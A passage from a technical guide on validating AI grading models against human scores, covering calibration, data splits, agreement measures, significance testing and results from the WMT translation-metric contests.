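| Prompt plus calibration | The company uses them to choose the wording, pick examples for the prompt and fit a correction to the grades. |
| Regression judge | The company uses them to train the weights and decide when to stop. |

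Suppose the raw prompted model, the calibrated prompted model and the regression judge grade the same test answers, with mean absolute errors of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55. The regression judge's error is 0.35 points lower than the raw model's, but calibration alone reduces the error by 0.30, so training a separate model reduces it by only another 0.05.

The company should repeat the test with different amounts of training data, such as 50, 200 and 1,600 answers. A straight-line correction needs few human scores because it has only two numbers to fit, while a small model keeps improving with much more data, as Choi and colleagues found with school essays. The calibrated prompt may therefore do better than the small model with 50 scores but worse with 1,600.

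AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how much calibration can change a result. It describes work in which 14 prompted judges marked outputs as valid or invalid. Taking the majority vote gave a worst-case error of 14.8%. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges rejected it cut this to 2.8%, and a regression fitted to five sets of human labels cut it to 1.2%. The labels took about 200 hours of work. A trained judge with an error of 5% would look much better than the majority vote but worse than the other two methods.

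The large model should also get a carefully written prompt, because beating a well-prompted model is better evidence for training than beating a casually prompted one. Ni (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, trained a judge with 4 billion parameters and compared it with leading large models, using prompts designed to get their best performance. The small judge was the only one that could take over part of the grading on both main datasets while keeping errors among its own decisions below 10%.

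### Splitting by question and by chatbot

Suppose the 3,000 graded answers come from six chatbots that each answered the same 500 questions. If the company picks its test answers at random, nearly every test question will also appear in the training data with another chatbot's answer. The regression judge can then learn that answers to a certain question usually score low, and mark down a new answer to that question without assessing it. It can also learn to reward the habits of a chatbot that usually scores well, such as opening every reply with a summary.

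The company can prevent both by holding out 100 questions and two chatbots:

| | Four chatbots used in training | Two held-out chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions used in training | 1,600 training answers | 800 answers |
| 100 held-out questions | 400 answers | 200 answers |

The 200 answers in the bottom right corner are the strictest test, because both the question and the chatbot are new to the judge. The other two groups help explain why a judge fails this test. A judge that does well on the 400 answers and badly on these 200 probably depends on the style of the chatbots it trained on.

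A test set of 200 is small, so the company can rotate the held-out parts, using five groups of questions and three pairs of chatbots. Every answer then falls into the strict test exactly once in 15 rounds. This requires training the regression judge 15 times, which is practical for a small model.

The split also applies to the prompted judge. If the company chooses the prompt's wording by checking it against test answers, or includes a graded answer to a test question as an example, the prompted judge gets the same kind of advantage. A public test set may also have been in a large model's original training data. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, checked for this by having models continue passages from the essays and measuring the overlap with the real text. Testing on the company's own unpublished answers avoids this problem.

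### Test scores from people

Even when the training and test sets don't overlap, a comparison can be unfair if a language model supplied the scores. Suppose GPT-4 grades the answers in both sets and favors long answers more than people do. A judge trained on those grades learns the same bias, which raises its test score. A judge without the bias scores lower, even when its grades are closer to those people would give.

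A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1, and GPT-4's grades equal the human score plus an error that has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to quality. The trained judge copies GPT-4 perfectly. A rival judge makes its own errors, which have a variance of 0.25 and are unrelated to GPT-4's.

| Source of the test scores | Trained judge's correlation | Rival judge's correlation |
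|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| People | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The trained judge easily beats the prompted large model when the test scores come from GPT-4, but loses to it when they come from people. TRACT's results fit this pattern. Its correlation was far higher on the test set scored by GPT-4 than on the others, although those sets also differed in other ways.

Scores from a model can be useful for training, since they are cheap, but the test scores have to come from people who know the language and subject that the judge will grade. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, that treated a model's choices between answers as correct by default. Such a study can't show whether the model judges Telugu badly. Of the 33 papers in the review, 15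 used judges from only one model family.

### How the measure picks the winner

Even with a fair design, the choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose people and two judges score five texts:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge A | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Judge A puts the texts in the right order but scores the weak ones too high, so its correlation with human scores is 1 and its mean absolute error is 1.0. Judge B uses the scale as people do but swaps two pairs of neighbouring texts, which gives it a correlation of 0.8 and a mean absolute error of 0.8. A will therefore look better in a report that gives only correlations, and B in one that gives only errors.

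Doubling A's scores and subtracting 5 turns them into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which eliminates its error. Rescaling B's scores with the line that fits best by squared error, 0.8 times the score plus 0.6, leaves its mean absolute error at 0.8, because a rising line can't change the order in which B ranks the texts.

Judge A is better if the company can fit a line. If the company has to use the raw scores to withdraw every answer that people would score below 3, judge A would miss texts 1 and 2, while judge B would catch text 1, miss text 2 and wrongly withdraw text 3.

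A regression judge learns the human scale during training, but a raw prompted judge has not been fitted to it. Comparing their absolute errors without calibration therefore gives the regression judge an advantage that a few dozen human scores might remove. Correlation removes that advantage but doesn't show whether a judge needs calibration. The fairest report gives both measures, with errors before and after a correction fitted on the training answers. Fitting the correction on the test answers, as in the five-text example, would make the corrected judge look better than it is.

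*LLM Judges as Raters* found that essay-grading models differ greatly in severity. The agreement statistics used to choose judges don't show these differences. Measuring and correcting for severity costs a few hundred dollars and uses methods that testing organisations have applied to human raters for decades.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Someone choosing between two chatbots needs a judge that ranks them correctly, even if it gets some individual scores wrong. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) proposed measuring this with pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of systems that a judge ranks in the same order as people do. The measure is less reliable when two systems are about equally good, because the human order is then nearly random and a judge can match it by luck.

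*Soft pairwise accuracy* compares how confident people and the judge are as well as which system they favour. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, define it for $N$ systems as

$$\text{SPA} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|\right),$$

where $p^h_{ij}$ comes from the human scores and $p^m_{ij}$ from the judge's. Each $p$ is the result of a *permutation test*. The software takes the scores of chatbots $i$ and $j$ on the same questions and, for each question, randomly decides whether to swap the two. It then recalculates the average difference and repeats this 1,000 times. The value of $p$ is the share of shuffles in which chatbot $i$'s lead is at least as large as in the real data. If $p$ is near 0, chatbot $i$ is clearly better. Near 1 it is clearly worse, and near 0.5 the two are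 hard to tell apart.

Here is an example with three chatbots:

| Pair | $p$ from people | $p$ from the judge | Credit in pairwise accuracy | Credit in soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| X and Z | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Y and Z | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.83 |

People are sure that X beats Y, but the judge barely favours X, so the judge loses some credit. Neither people nor the judge has a clear preference between Y and Z. Plain pairwise accuracy gives the judge no credit for that pair because people slightly prefer one and the judge slightly prefers the other.

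The softer measure also distinguishes better between judges. Thompson and colleagues compared 21 judges on 14 translation systems, using the 2022 WMT data for English to German. Plain pairwise accuracy gave the judges only 11 different values, including a five-way tie, while the soft version gave each judge a different value. The number of judge pairs with a statistically significant difference rose from 108 to 163, out of 210.

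One drawback of soft pairwise accuracy is that human confidence depends on how many answers people graded. With few human scores, a real difference may look uncertain, and a judge that detects it confidently will score lower despite being right. The company should therefore compare judges' soft pairwise accuracies only on the same set of human scores.

### Pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties

Accuracy on pairs also works for individual texts, but ties become a problem. Many good translations contain no errors, so raters give them the same score. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) found that human scores for two translations of the same sentence tied in 53% of English to German pairs. Two regression judges, MetricX and COMET-22, tied in only 0.7% and 1.3% because they output long decimals, while a prompted GPT-4 tied in 69.6%.

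Deutsch and colleagues count a pair as correct if the judge ranks it as people do or if both give a tie:

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $D$ the number in opposite orders. $T_h$ counts pairs that tie only in the human scores, $T_m$ those that tie only in the judge's scores, and $T_{hm}$ those that tie in both.

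Older measures of rank agreement can give too little credit for correct ties. Suppose people give six translations the error scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One judge gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Of the 15 pairs, the first judge gets one in the wrong order and the second misses all six ties, so their accuracies are 0.93 and 0.60. A common version of Kendall's rank correlation rates them almost equally, at 0.78 and 0.77.

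Counting ties this way would be unfair to most regression judges. Suppose one gives the six translations 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 0.04, 1.3 and 2.1. It clearly separates the four perfect translations from the other two, but it scores the four a few hundredths apart, so all six pairs among them count as wrong. *Tie calibration* fixes this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, which is chosen to give the highest accuracy. With a threshold of 0.1, the judge's accuracy rises from 0.60 to 1.00.

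The threshold is one more setting fitted to human scores. A careful evaluator would choose it separately for each judge, using the training answers, and keep it fixed for the test. The 2025 WMT contest used tie-calibrated accuracy for individual translations and soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems.

The contest calculates the tie-calibrated measure within each source sentence and then averages over sentences. Pooling all translations would raise a judge's score for detecting which sentences are hard to translate, even though that doesn't help it pick the better translation of a sentence. For the company, this means comparing the six chatbots' answers to the same question. If the company wants absolute grades, it needs the pooled results too, because it must then compare answers to different questions.

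### People as a yardstick

A correlation of 0.6 with human scores might be excellent for poetry and poor for arithmetic. Researchers usually interpret it by checking how well people agree with each other on the same texts. Most translations in the 2025 WMT contest had scores from two people, so Lavie and colleagues could treat one person's scores as a judge model's and test them against the other's.

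People and judges have to be compared against the same target. In the earlier case, one rater's scores correlate at 0.71 with the true ones, and two such raters correlate at 0.50 with each other. A judge that correlates at 0.65 with the true scores is slightly worse than one rater. Yet it would correlate at 0.56 with the average of three raters, which could make it seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Its correlation with a single rater is 0.46, which is correctly below the human figure of 0.50.

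Percent agreement is also misleading when most texts are fine, because it ignores agreement by chance. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), language models looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a test set of paired English sentences. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of items, more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But only 5.5% of the items were faulty, so a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed about 94.5% of the time. The models found 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person found 47%.

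The same study reports the result more usefully, as the number of people a judge can match. It calculated F1, which balances how many faults a judge finds against how many of the faults it reports are real, for panels of one, three and five people. On BLiMP, the best model matched one person but not three, and the other six models did worse than one person.

### Control judges

A judge can agree with people without grading the way its owner thinks it does. A *control judge* tests for this. It works like the real judge but lacks something needed to grade properly. If it agrees with people almost as well, the real judge may be relying on a shortcut.

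Translation researchers call such judges sentinels, an idea that *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) credits to Perrella and colleagues (2024). Two took part in the 2025 WMT contest. One reads only the source sentence and the other only the translation, so neither can check whether the translation preserves the meaning. Both are suitable controls for regression judges because they are also small models trained on human scores, and that training is enough to teach them that long sentences tend to get worse translations or that fluent translations get better scores.

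The company could build two controls for each judge, one given only the question and the other only the answer. For the regression judge, it would train each control on the same human scores. For the prompted judge, it would delete the answer or the question from the prompt and calibrate the result in the same way. The question-only control gives all six chatbots' answers to a question the same score, so it can't pick the best one. If it still has a high pooled correlation, part of every judge's pooled correlation comes from predicting which questions are hard.

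*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) extends this idea to answers that may cite an outdated legal clause. Some judges saw the old and new versions of the clause, and others also saw a line from an official record stating whether the cited clause was still in force. The researchers damaged the record by deleting a quarter or half of its links or by adding false ones. A judge got credit for catching an outdated citation only if it gave the right reason, and it lost credit for calling the citation in a correct answer outdated. The researchers also ran a simple lookup in the same record without a language model. If a judge with the record only matches the lookup, the record accounts for the judge's performance, and the company could save the cost of the model.

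### Testing the difference

Suppose the regression judge has a correlation of 0.68 with people and the calibrated prompted judge has 0.65. The gap could be luck. Both judges should grade the same test answers, because they tend to find the same answers difficult and much of the luck then cancels out. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2c\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2},$$

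where $c$ is the correlation between the random errors in the two results. If each standard error is 0.03 and $c$ is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.019. With separate test sets $c$ would be 0 and the standard error 0.042, so the company would need about five times as many answers for the same precision.

A *paired bootstrap* estimates this uncertainty without a formula. The software draws test questions at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original set. It calculates both judges' correlations on the drawn questions and records the difference, then repeats this thousands of times. If the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero, the lead is unlikely to be luck.

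The comparison should sample questions rather than single answers. A judge is likely to make similar mistakes on six answers to the same confusing question, so these carry less information than six answers to unrelated questions. If the errors within a question correlate at 0.3, 600 answers to 100 questions carry as much information as $600/(1 + 5 \times 0.3) = 240$ independent answers. Ni found that a method that treated all texts as independent approved a judge for 98% of the grading, but the judge exceeded the error limit in 17.5% of the resamples by task.

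The bootstrap measures random variation from the choice of questions but not from training. A regression judge's head starts with random weights, and the training answers are presented in random order, so a second training run gives slightly different scores. The company should train the judge several times and report the spread in scores. It should also repeat the prompted judge's grading if the grades vary from call to call.

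### The alternative annotator test

None of the measures so far shows whether a judge is good enough to stand in for a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) provide a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 texts. They designed it for prompted models, but it works for anything that outputs a score.

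The test leaves out one rater $j$ at a time. For each text, it checks whether the judge or the omitted rater comes closer to the scores of the remaining raters. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the rater is at least as close. Ties count toward both. The judge beats rater $j$ if the data support

$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

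at the chosen level of significance. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects that a judge is cheaper than a person, so it may be slightly worse and still be worth using. After a correction for running several tests at once, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose that on 100 texts the judge is closer in 25 cases, the rater is closer in 20 and they tie in 55. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.75. With no allowance, the judge's lead of 0.05 could easily be luck ($p \approx 0.23$). With an allowance of 0.1, the judge beats this rater before the correction ($p \approx 0.01$). Because the allowance $\varepsilon$ can change the outcome, the company must choose it before seeing the results.

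Calderon and colleagues rank judges by the average of $\rho_j^f$ over all raters, which is the chance that a judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater. This average can separate two judges that both pass. They tested six models with four ways of prompting, and at least one combination passed on nine of their ten datasets. With 24 attempts per dataset, some passes may be partly luck, so a company that tries many prompts should run the final test on fresh texts.

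The test can favour regression judges because they can output fractional scores, which has little to do with judgement. Suppose the remaining raters gave a text 3 and 4. A judge that outputs 3.5 has a root mean squared distance of 0.50 from them, but a rater or a prompted judge limited to whole numbers can do no better than 0.71. Using the prompted judge's expected value instead of its written grade removes this advantage.

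A harder limitation is that the same raters must score every text, and in many datasets they don't. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. On many random samples of texts, it draws three human scores per text, replaces one with the judge's and measures how much agreement among the three changes. Agreement is measured by *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human scores agree at 0.60, the scores that include the judge's must agree at 0.56 or higher. If the human scores agree at 0.90, the minimum is 0.89. The judge passes only if a larger loss is ruled out at the 5% significance level.

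In simulations with 100 texts, the new test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 current models and 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard step-by-step prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each case. Results depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed on four datasets, including one with a human agreement of 0.90. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

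### When raters share few texts

Companies often divide texts among many raters so that more texts get graded, which leaves any two raters with few texts in common. This saves money on training data but makes human agreement a less reliable benchmark for judge models. If two raters each score 400 texts and share 5% of them, their agreement is measured on 20 texts. A correlation of 0.6 then has a standard error of about 0.15, so the true figure could plausibly be 0.3 or 0.85. With 25% overlap they share 100 texts, and the standard error falls to about 0.06.

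SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026) is an AI-written digest of a September 2026 paper with the same title. It reports that, with 5% overlap between pairs of raters, decisions about whether to use a judge were wrong 25% of the time and attempts to find the best of ten judges failed 65% of the time. Picking at random would fail 90% of the time, so the scores still carried some information. The digest recommends an overlap of about 25% unless a judge is close to the borderline. It also recommends choosing the shared texts from the groups most informative about the judge, which can halve the number of good judges wrongly rejected compared with choosing texts at random.

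The company can have one person grade each training answer, since random errors partly cancel out over many answers. Several people should grade each test answer.

### How many human scores a judge saves

All the methods above treat a judge as a replacement for people. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) propose ranking judges by how much human grading they save when people still grade some of the texts. The method builds on *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that uses many automatic scores to make an estimate from a few human scores more precise.

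Suppose the company wants to know how much better chatbot X is than chatbot Y. People grade both chatbots' answers to $L$ questions, and the judge grades their answers to those questions and to $U$ others. For question $j$, let $d_j$ be the difference between the two human scores and $f_j$ the difference between the judge's scores. The estimate is

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{other}} f_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{graded}} (d_j - \lambda f_j).$$

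The first part uses the judge's scores on the ungraded questions. The second uses the human scores to correct the judge's average error. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the judge's scores get, and for any fixed value the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. When the judge is useless, the best $\lambda$ is 0 and the formula uses only the human scores.

If the judge grades far more questions than people do, the share of human grading it saves is roughly the squared correlation between $d_j$ and $f_j$. Averaged over all pairs of chatbots, this is the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*. A value of 0.4 means that people can grade 40% fewer questions without making the company's answer less precise. Because the correlation is squared, weak judges save little. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, which reduces 500 human-graded questions to 320, but a correlation of 0.3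 saves only 9%.

In the five-text example, judge A's generosity would not lower its result on this measure, because a linear error in the scores doesn't affect the correlation between differences. That makes the measure fair to uncalibrated prompted judges, but it also means that a high value is no reason to trust a single grade. Squaring the correlation also discards its sign, so a judge that consistently prefers the worse chatbot can save as much work as one that consistently prefers the better chatbot.

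The correction has to use human scores for both chatbots. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns that using one calibration for several models can identify the wrong winner with high confidence. For example, suppose people would give X an average of 3.0 and Y 3.2, but the judge gives them 3.5 and 3.3 because it is biased toward X's style. If the company grades only X's answers by hand and subtracts the judge's error of 0.5 from both averages, X still appears to lead by 0.2. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends choosing the questions for human grading at random, grading the same questions for every system and collecting at least 30 human scores per system.

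### A checklist

1. Give both judges the same question, answer, reference and rubric.
2. Compare a raw prompt, a calibrated prompt and a trained model, and let the last two use the same human scores.
3. Keep test questions and the chatbots that answered them out of training, prompt selection and calibration.
4. Use human scores for the test, with several raters on the same texts.
5. Report a measure of order and a measure of distance, with errors before and after calibration.
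6. Choose the measure that fits the job: soft pairwise accuracy for ranking systems, tie-calibrated accuracy for ranking texts, and absolute error for grades with a fixed cut-off.
7. Test a human rater against the same target as the judges.
8. Run a control judge that can't see the question or the answer.
9. Resample whole questions to test whether the winner's lead could be luck.

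## Agreement with people in translation

The longest public record of judges tested against people comes from translation. The organisers of WMT, the annual translation competition, use human scores to rank the systems that enter, then reuse those scores to test automated judges. WMT (2026) links to human scores from every year since 2008. Developers can use these scores to train a regression judge or to choose a prompt for a large model.

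Nobody can tune a judge on the current year's human scores. In 2026, teams had to submit their judges' scores by 2 August, and the human scoring was due to finish around September. But results from different years aren't comparable, because the organisers keep changing the languages, the way people score and the measure of agreement.

### The 2026 results

The 2026 contest covered 21 language pairs. Raters saw three translations of the same passage at once, marked the errors in each and gave each a score from 0 to 100. WMT (2026) asked teams that couldn't cover every language pair to start with eight, including Czech to German, English to Indonesian and English to Northern Sámi.

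The organisers' findings paper gives results for those eight pairs, and *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints some of them. In the table, *segment level* means agreement with people on individual passages, and *system level* means agreement with them on which translation systems are better. A perfect judge would score 1 on both.

| Judge | Type | Uses a reference | Segment level | System level |
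|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Prompted | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompted | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Regression | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Formula | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Regression, also marks errors | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Prompted | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | Word matching by vectors | Yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
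| COMETKiwi | Regression | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

chrF and BERTScore rate translations without being trained on human scores. chrF counts the short sequences of letters that a translation shares with the reference, and BERTScore compares the vectors that a pretrained model computes for the words in each text.

Gemini 3.6 Flash beat every regression judge in the table at both levels without using a reference translation. But these regression judges are old. COMET-22 dates from 2022 and was trained mostly on human scores collected between 2017 and 2019. The table doesn't show how Gemini compares with a recent regression judge such as MetricX-25, which has a much larger and newer backbone.

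*Hy-MT3* describes Gemini 3.6 Flash as the top-ranked official entry, so no newer regression judge in the contest can have had a higher average on these pairs. The gap may be small, though, since the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives the findings paper the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The subtitle suggests that small judges can do well, but it doesn't show whether training one is better than prompting one. A compact open model can be either trained or prompted, and the organisers planned to run two open model families, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, as baselines.

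The judge built on Llama 3.3 also used a prompt and no reference, but it did worse than COMET-22 on individual passages, so prompting alone doesn't explain Gemini's lead. At that level, Gemini led the Llama judge by 0.226, almost twice its lead over COMET-22. Some of that gap may come from differences in their prompts, but most of it probably reflects how well each model handles the languages.

References seem to matter a great deal for small judges. COMET-22 did better than COMETKiwi, its counterpart without a reference, by 0.184 at segment level and 0.138 at system level, although their different backbones may account for some of that. In earlier contests, professional translators usually wrote the references from scratch, but the 2026 references were machine translations that people had edited, or that software had generated and selected. A judge that relies on such a reference may favour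 the translation system that produced the draft.

### Longer prompts added little

Tencent's team built a prompted judge, TransRubric, which lists each error with its type and severity before giving a score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, its results were 0.744 at the segment level and 0.920 at the system level, compared with 0.736 and 0.924 for the contest's Gemini judge. The team tested its own judge outside the contest and gives no margin of error, so these differences are weak evidence that the error list helps. Nearly all of TransRubric's accuracy comes from the underlying model.

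Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, reached a similar design by a different method. They tested six prompting strategies against human scores from earlier contests and kept only the prompts that separated good translations from bad better than COMETKiwi and xCOMET-XL did. Among those that performed about equally well, they picked the cheapest. With this prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gives only a score, without listing errors, justifying the score or reasoning beforehand. They tuned the prompt on only two language pairs, English to Chinese and English to German, so its success on those pairs is weak evidence of how well it works on the other 19.

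### What the 2026 segment-level measure rewards

The segment-level figures for 2026 use a measure called *Pairwise Difference Pearson*, from DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*. Let $h_{is}$ be the human score for system $i$'s translation of passage $s$, and $m_{is}$ the judge's score. The measure takes two translations of the same passage, subtracts one score from the other, and correlates the judge's differences with the human ones over all passages:

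$$\text{PDP} = \text{corr}\big(m_{is} - m_{js},\; h_{is} - h_{js}\big)$$

Under Pairwise Difference Pearson, as under the tie-calibrated measure, a judge gains nothing by recognising that a passage is hard to translate. But large differences count for more than small ones. Suppose people's scores for three pairs of translations differ by 2, 2 and 40 points, and a judge's scores differ by −2, −2 and 40. The judge has two of the three pairs in the wrong order, so its plain pairwise accuracy is 0.33, but its Pairwise Difference Pearson is about 0.99 if each pair counts in both directions.

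Whether that is too generous depends on the job. For catching bad translations, almost only the 40-point difference matters, but a company that picks the best of five good translations also needs the small differences to be right.

### The split result of 2025

The 2025 contest used other measures and had very different results. It covered 16 language pairs and 48 judges, with output from around 20 translation systems for each pair. For 14 of the pairs, raters gave ESA scores from 0 to 100, and their guidelines described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect. For the other two, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean, they used the error-counting method MQM.

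The table gives some of the results from Lavie and colleagues for language pairs with references, as soft pairwise accuracy at system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at segment level:

| Judge | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| MetricX-25 | Regression | 0.711 | 0.530 |

The prompted models were clearly better at ranking translation systems, and the regression judge was better at ranking individual translations. But the top three places at this segment level went to YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which compare a translation with the reference and are not trained on human scores. YiSi-1 and BERTScore match words by their vectors. Trained judges had beaten such methods in previous years, and Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising.

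The prompted entries also included TASER. Its main version used no reference translation and ran on OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Newer models have since superseded all of these prompted models and some of those in the 2026 contest. *Hy-MT3*, for example, already tests translations by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

The control judge that read only the translation scored 0.494 at segment level, slightly more than GPT-4.1 and 0.036 less than MetricX-25. This suggests that either a judge can score close to the leading results by recognising fluent writing, or the measure doesn't separate good judges from poor ones very well.

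A year earlier, at WMT24, the two approaches had been almost level. Averaged over both kinds of agreement, Google's regression judge MetricX-24-Hybrid scored 0.721, XCOMET scored 0.719, and GEMBA-ESA, which prompted GPT-4, scored 0.711. WMT24 had far fewer language pairs than the next year's contest, and its segments were single sentences.

### How a judge can rank systems well and single texts poorly

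Averaging removes random errors but leaves consistent ones. Suppose the judge's score differs from the human score for three reasons:

$$m_{is} = h_{is} + a_i + b_s + e_{is}$$

Here $a_i$ is a bias for or against system $i$, $b_s$ is an error that affects every translation of passage $s$ equally, and $e_{is}$ is a random error on one translation. When the judge compares two translations of the same passage, $b_s$ cancels out and the other two errors remain. When it compares two systems over $n$ passages, the average random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bias stays the same size.

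Suppose people score system X an average of 2 points higher than system Y. One judge has no bias, but its random errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. Another judge's random errors have a standard deviation of only 5 points, but it wrongly adds 3 points to every translation by Y.

| Chance of a correct verdict | Noisy judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| On one passage, where X's translation is 10 points better | 68% | 84% |
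| On the two systems, averaged over 400 passages | 97% | less than 1% |

The biased judge is better at comparing individual translations, but it is almost certain to choose the wrong system. Adding more passages would only make that error more consistent.

GPT-4.1 and MetricX-25 may differ in how much of their error is consistent bias and how much is random. A regression judge such as MetricX-25 learned from translations by older systems, so it could consistently overrate or underrate the style of newer ones. It could also overrate systems whose developers trained them to score well on similar judges. The published averages fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they don't separate bias from random error.

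Ties offer another explanation for the prompted judges' weak segment-level results. Tie calibration can turn a small difference between two scores into a tie, but it can't break a tie. Suppose people give equal scores to 10% of pairs. A prompted judge that often repeats the same few grades ties on 40% of pairs, chosen independently of the human ties, and gets 70% of the remaining human preferences right. Its accuracy is

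$$0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.42.$$

A judge that gives decimal scores, never ties and gets 60% of human preferences right has an accuracy of $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. This is much higher than the prompted judge's accuracy, although the prompted judge is right more often when both judges express a preference. The prompted judge's ties do little harm at system level, because the averages of several hundred whole-number grades are rarely equal.

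If people did tie on about 10% of pairs in 2025, a judge that output random decimals would have scored about 0.45, which is higher than Claude 4's 0.352. Claude's scores can't have been random, because it ranked whole systems very well. It most likely scored low because it often gave tied scores. On the same assumption about human ties, the control judge that read only the translation did slightly better than chance, and MetricX-25 was not far ahead of that control.

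Pairwise Difference Pearson penalizes ties less than the earlier measure. A judge that gives two translations the same score records a difference of 0, which lowers its result only slightly if people scored them 2 points apart. Part of the prompted judges' improvement between 2025 and 2026 could therefore come from the change of measure rather than from better models.

### Causes that remain open

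Lavie and colleagues concluded that the 2025 segment-level result needs further analysis. The result is hard to explain because the contest changed in several ways at once, and more than one of the changes could have hurt the trained judges' performance.

Each segment was a single sentence until 2024, but in 2025 the segments were passages of several sentences. Most of the human scores available for training a regression judge are for single sentences, and a judge trained only on those may handle passages less well.

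The texts also became harder. The organisers used software that estimates difficulty to choose source texts that were likely to be hard for translation systems. The texts included speech transcripts and social media posts, and the judges received only the text, without the original audio or screenshots.

Many of the languages were new to the contest, including Bhojpuri and Maasai. A regression judge has no human scores to train on in these languages, so it has to rely on what it learned from other languages. Prompted models have a related problem because their training data includes less text in these languages, but adding a language doesn't require retraining them.

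The choice of passages for human scoring may also have affected the results. To save effort, raters scored only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This might have helped chrF reach the leading group, although it wouldn't explain the success of BERTScore and YiSi-1 as easily.

By 2026 the longer passages had become standard. COMET-22 and chrF scored nearly the same at segment level (0.610 and 0.601), and chrF was still ahead at system level (0.890 to 0.862). So older regression judges were also weak relative to a simple formula outside the 2025 data and measures.

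### People find single translations hard to rank too

Tencent's team also compared TransRubric with ten professional annotators who had studied English. They all scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each of 217 source texts. English translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores became the standard.

The ten annotators preferred the same translation as the standard in 54.7% of pairs on average. TransRubric, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, did so in 59.9%. Three annotators did better, and the best reached 61.3%. With 651 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference between TransRubric and the best annotators could be due to chance. The comparison favors the annotators, since the standard came from their scores.

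Even the best annotator disagreed with the standard on more than a third of pairs. Competent translations of the same sentence differ little compared with the variation between raters. A low segment-level result on such texts can therefore come from noise in the human scores as much as from the judge's mistakes.

### African languages

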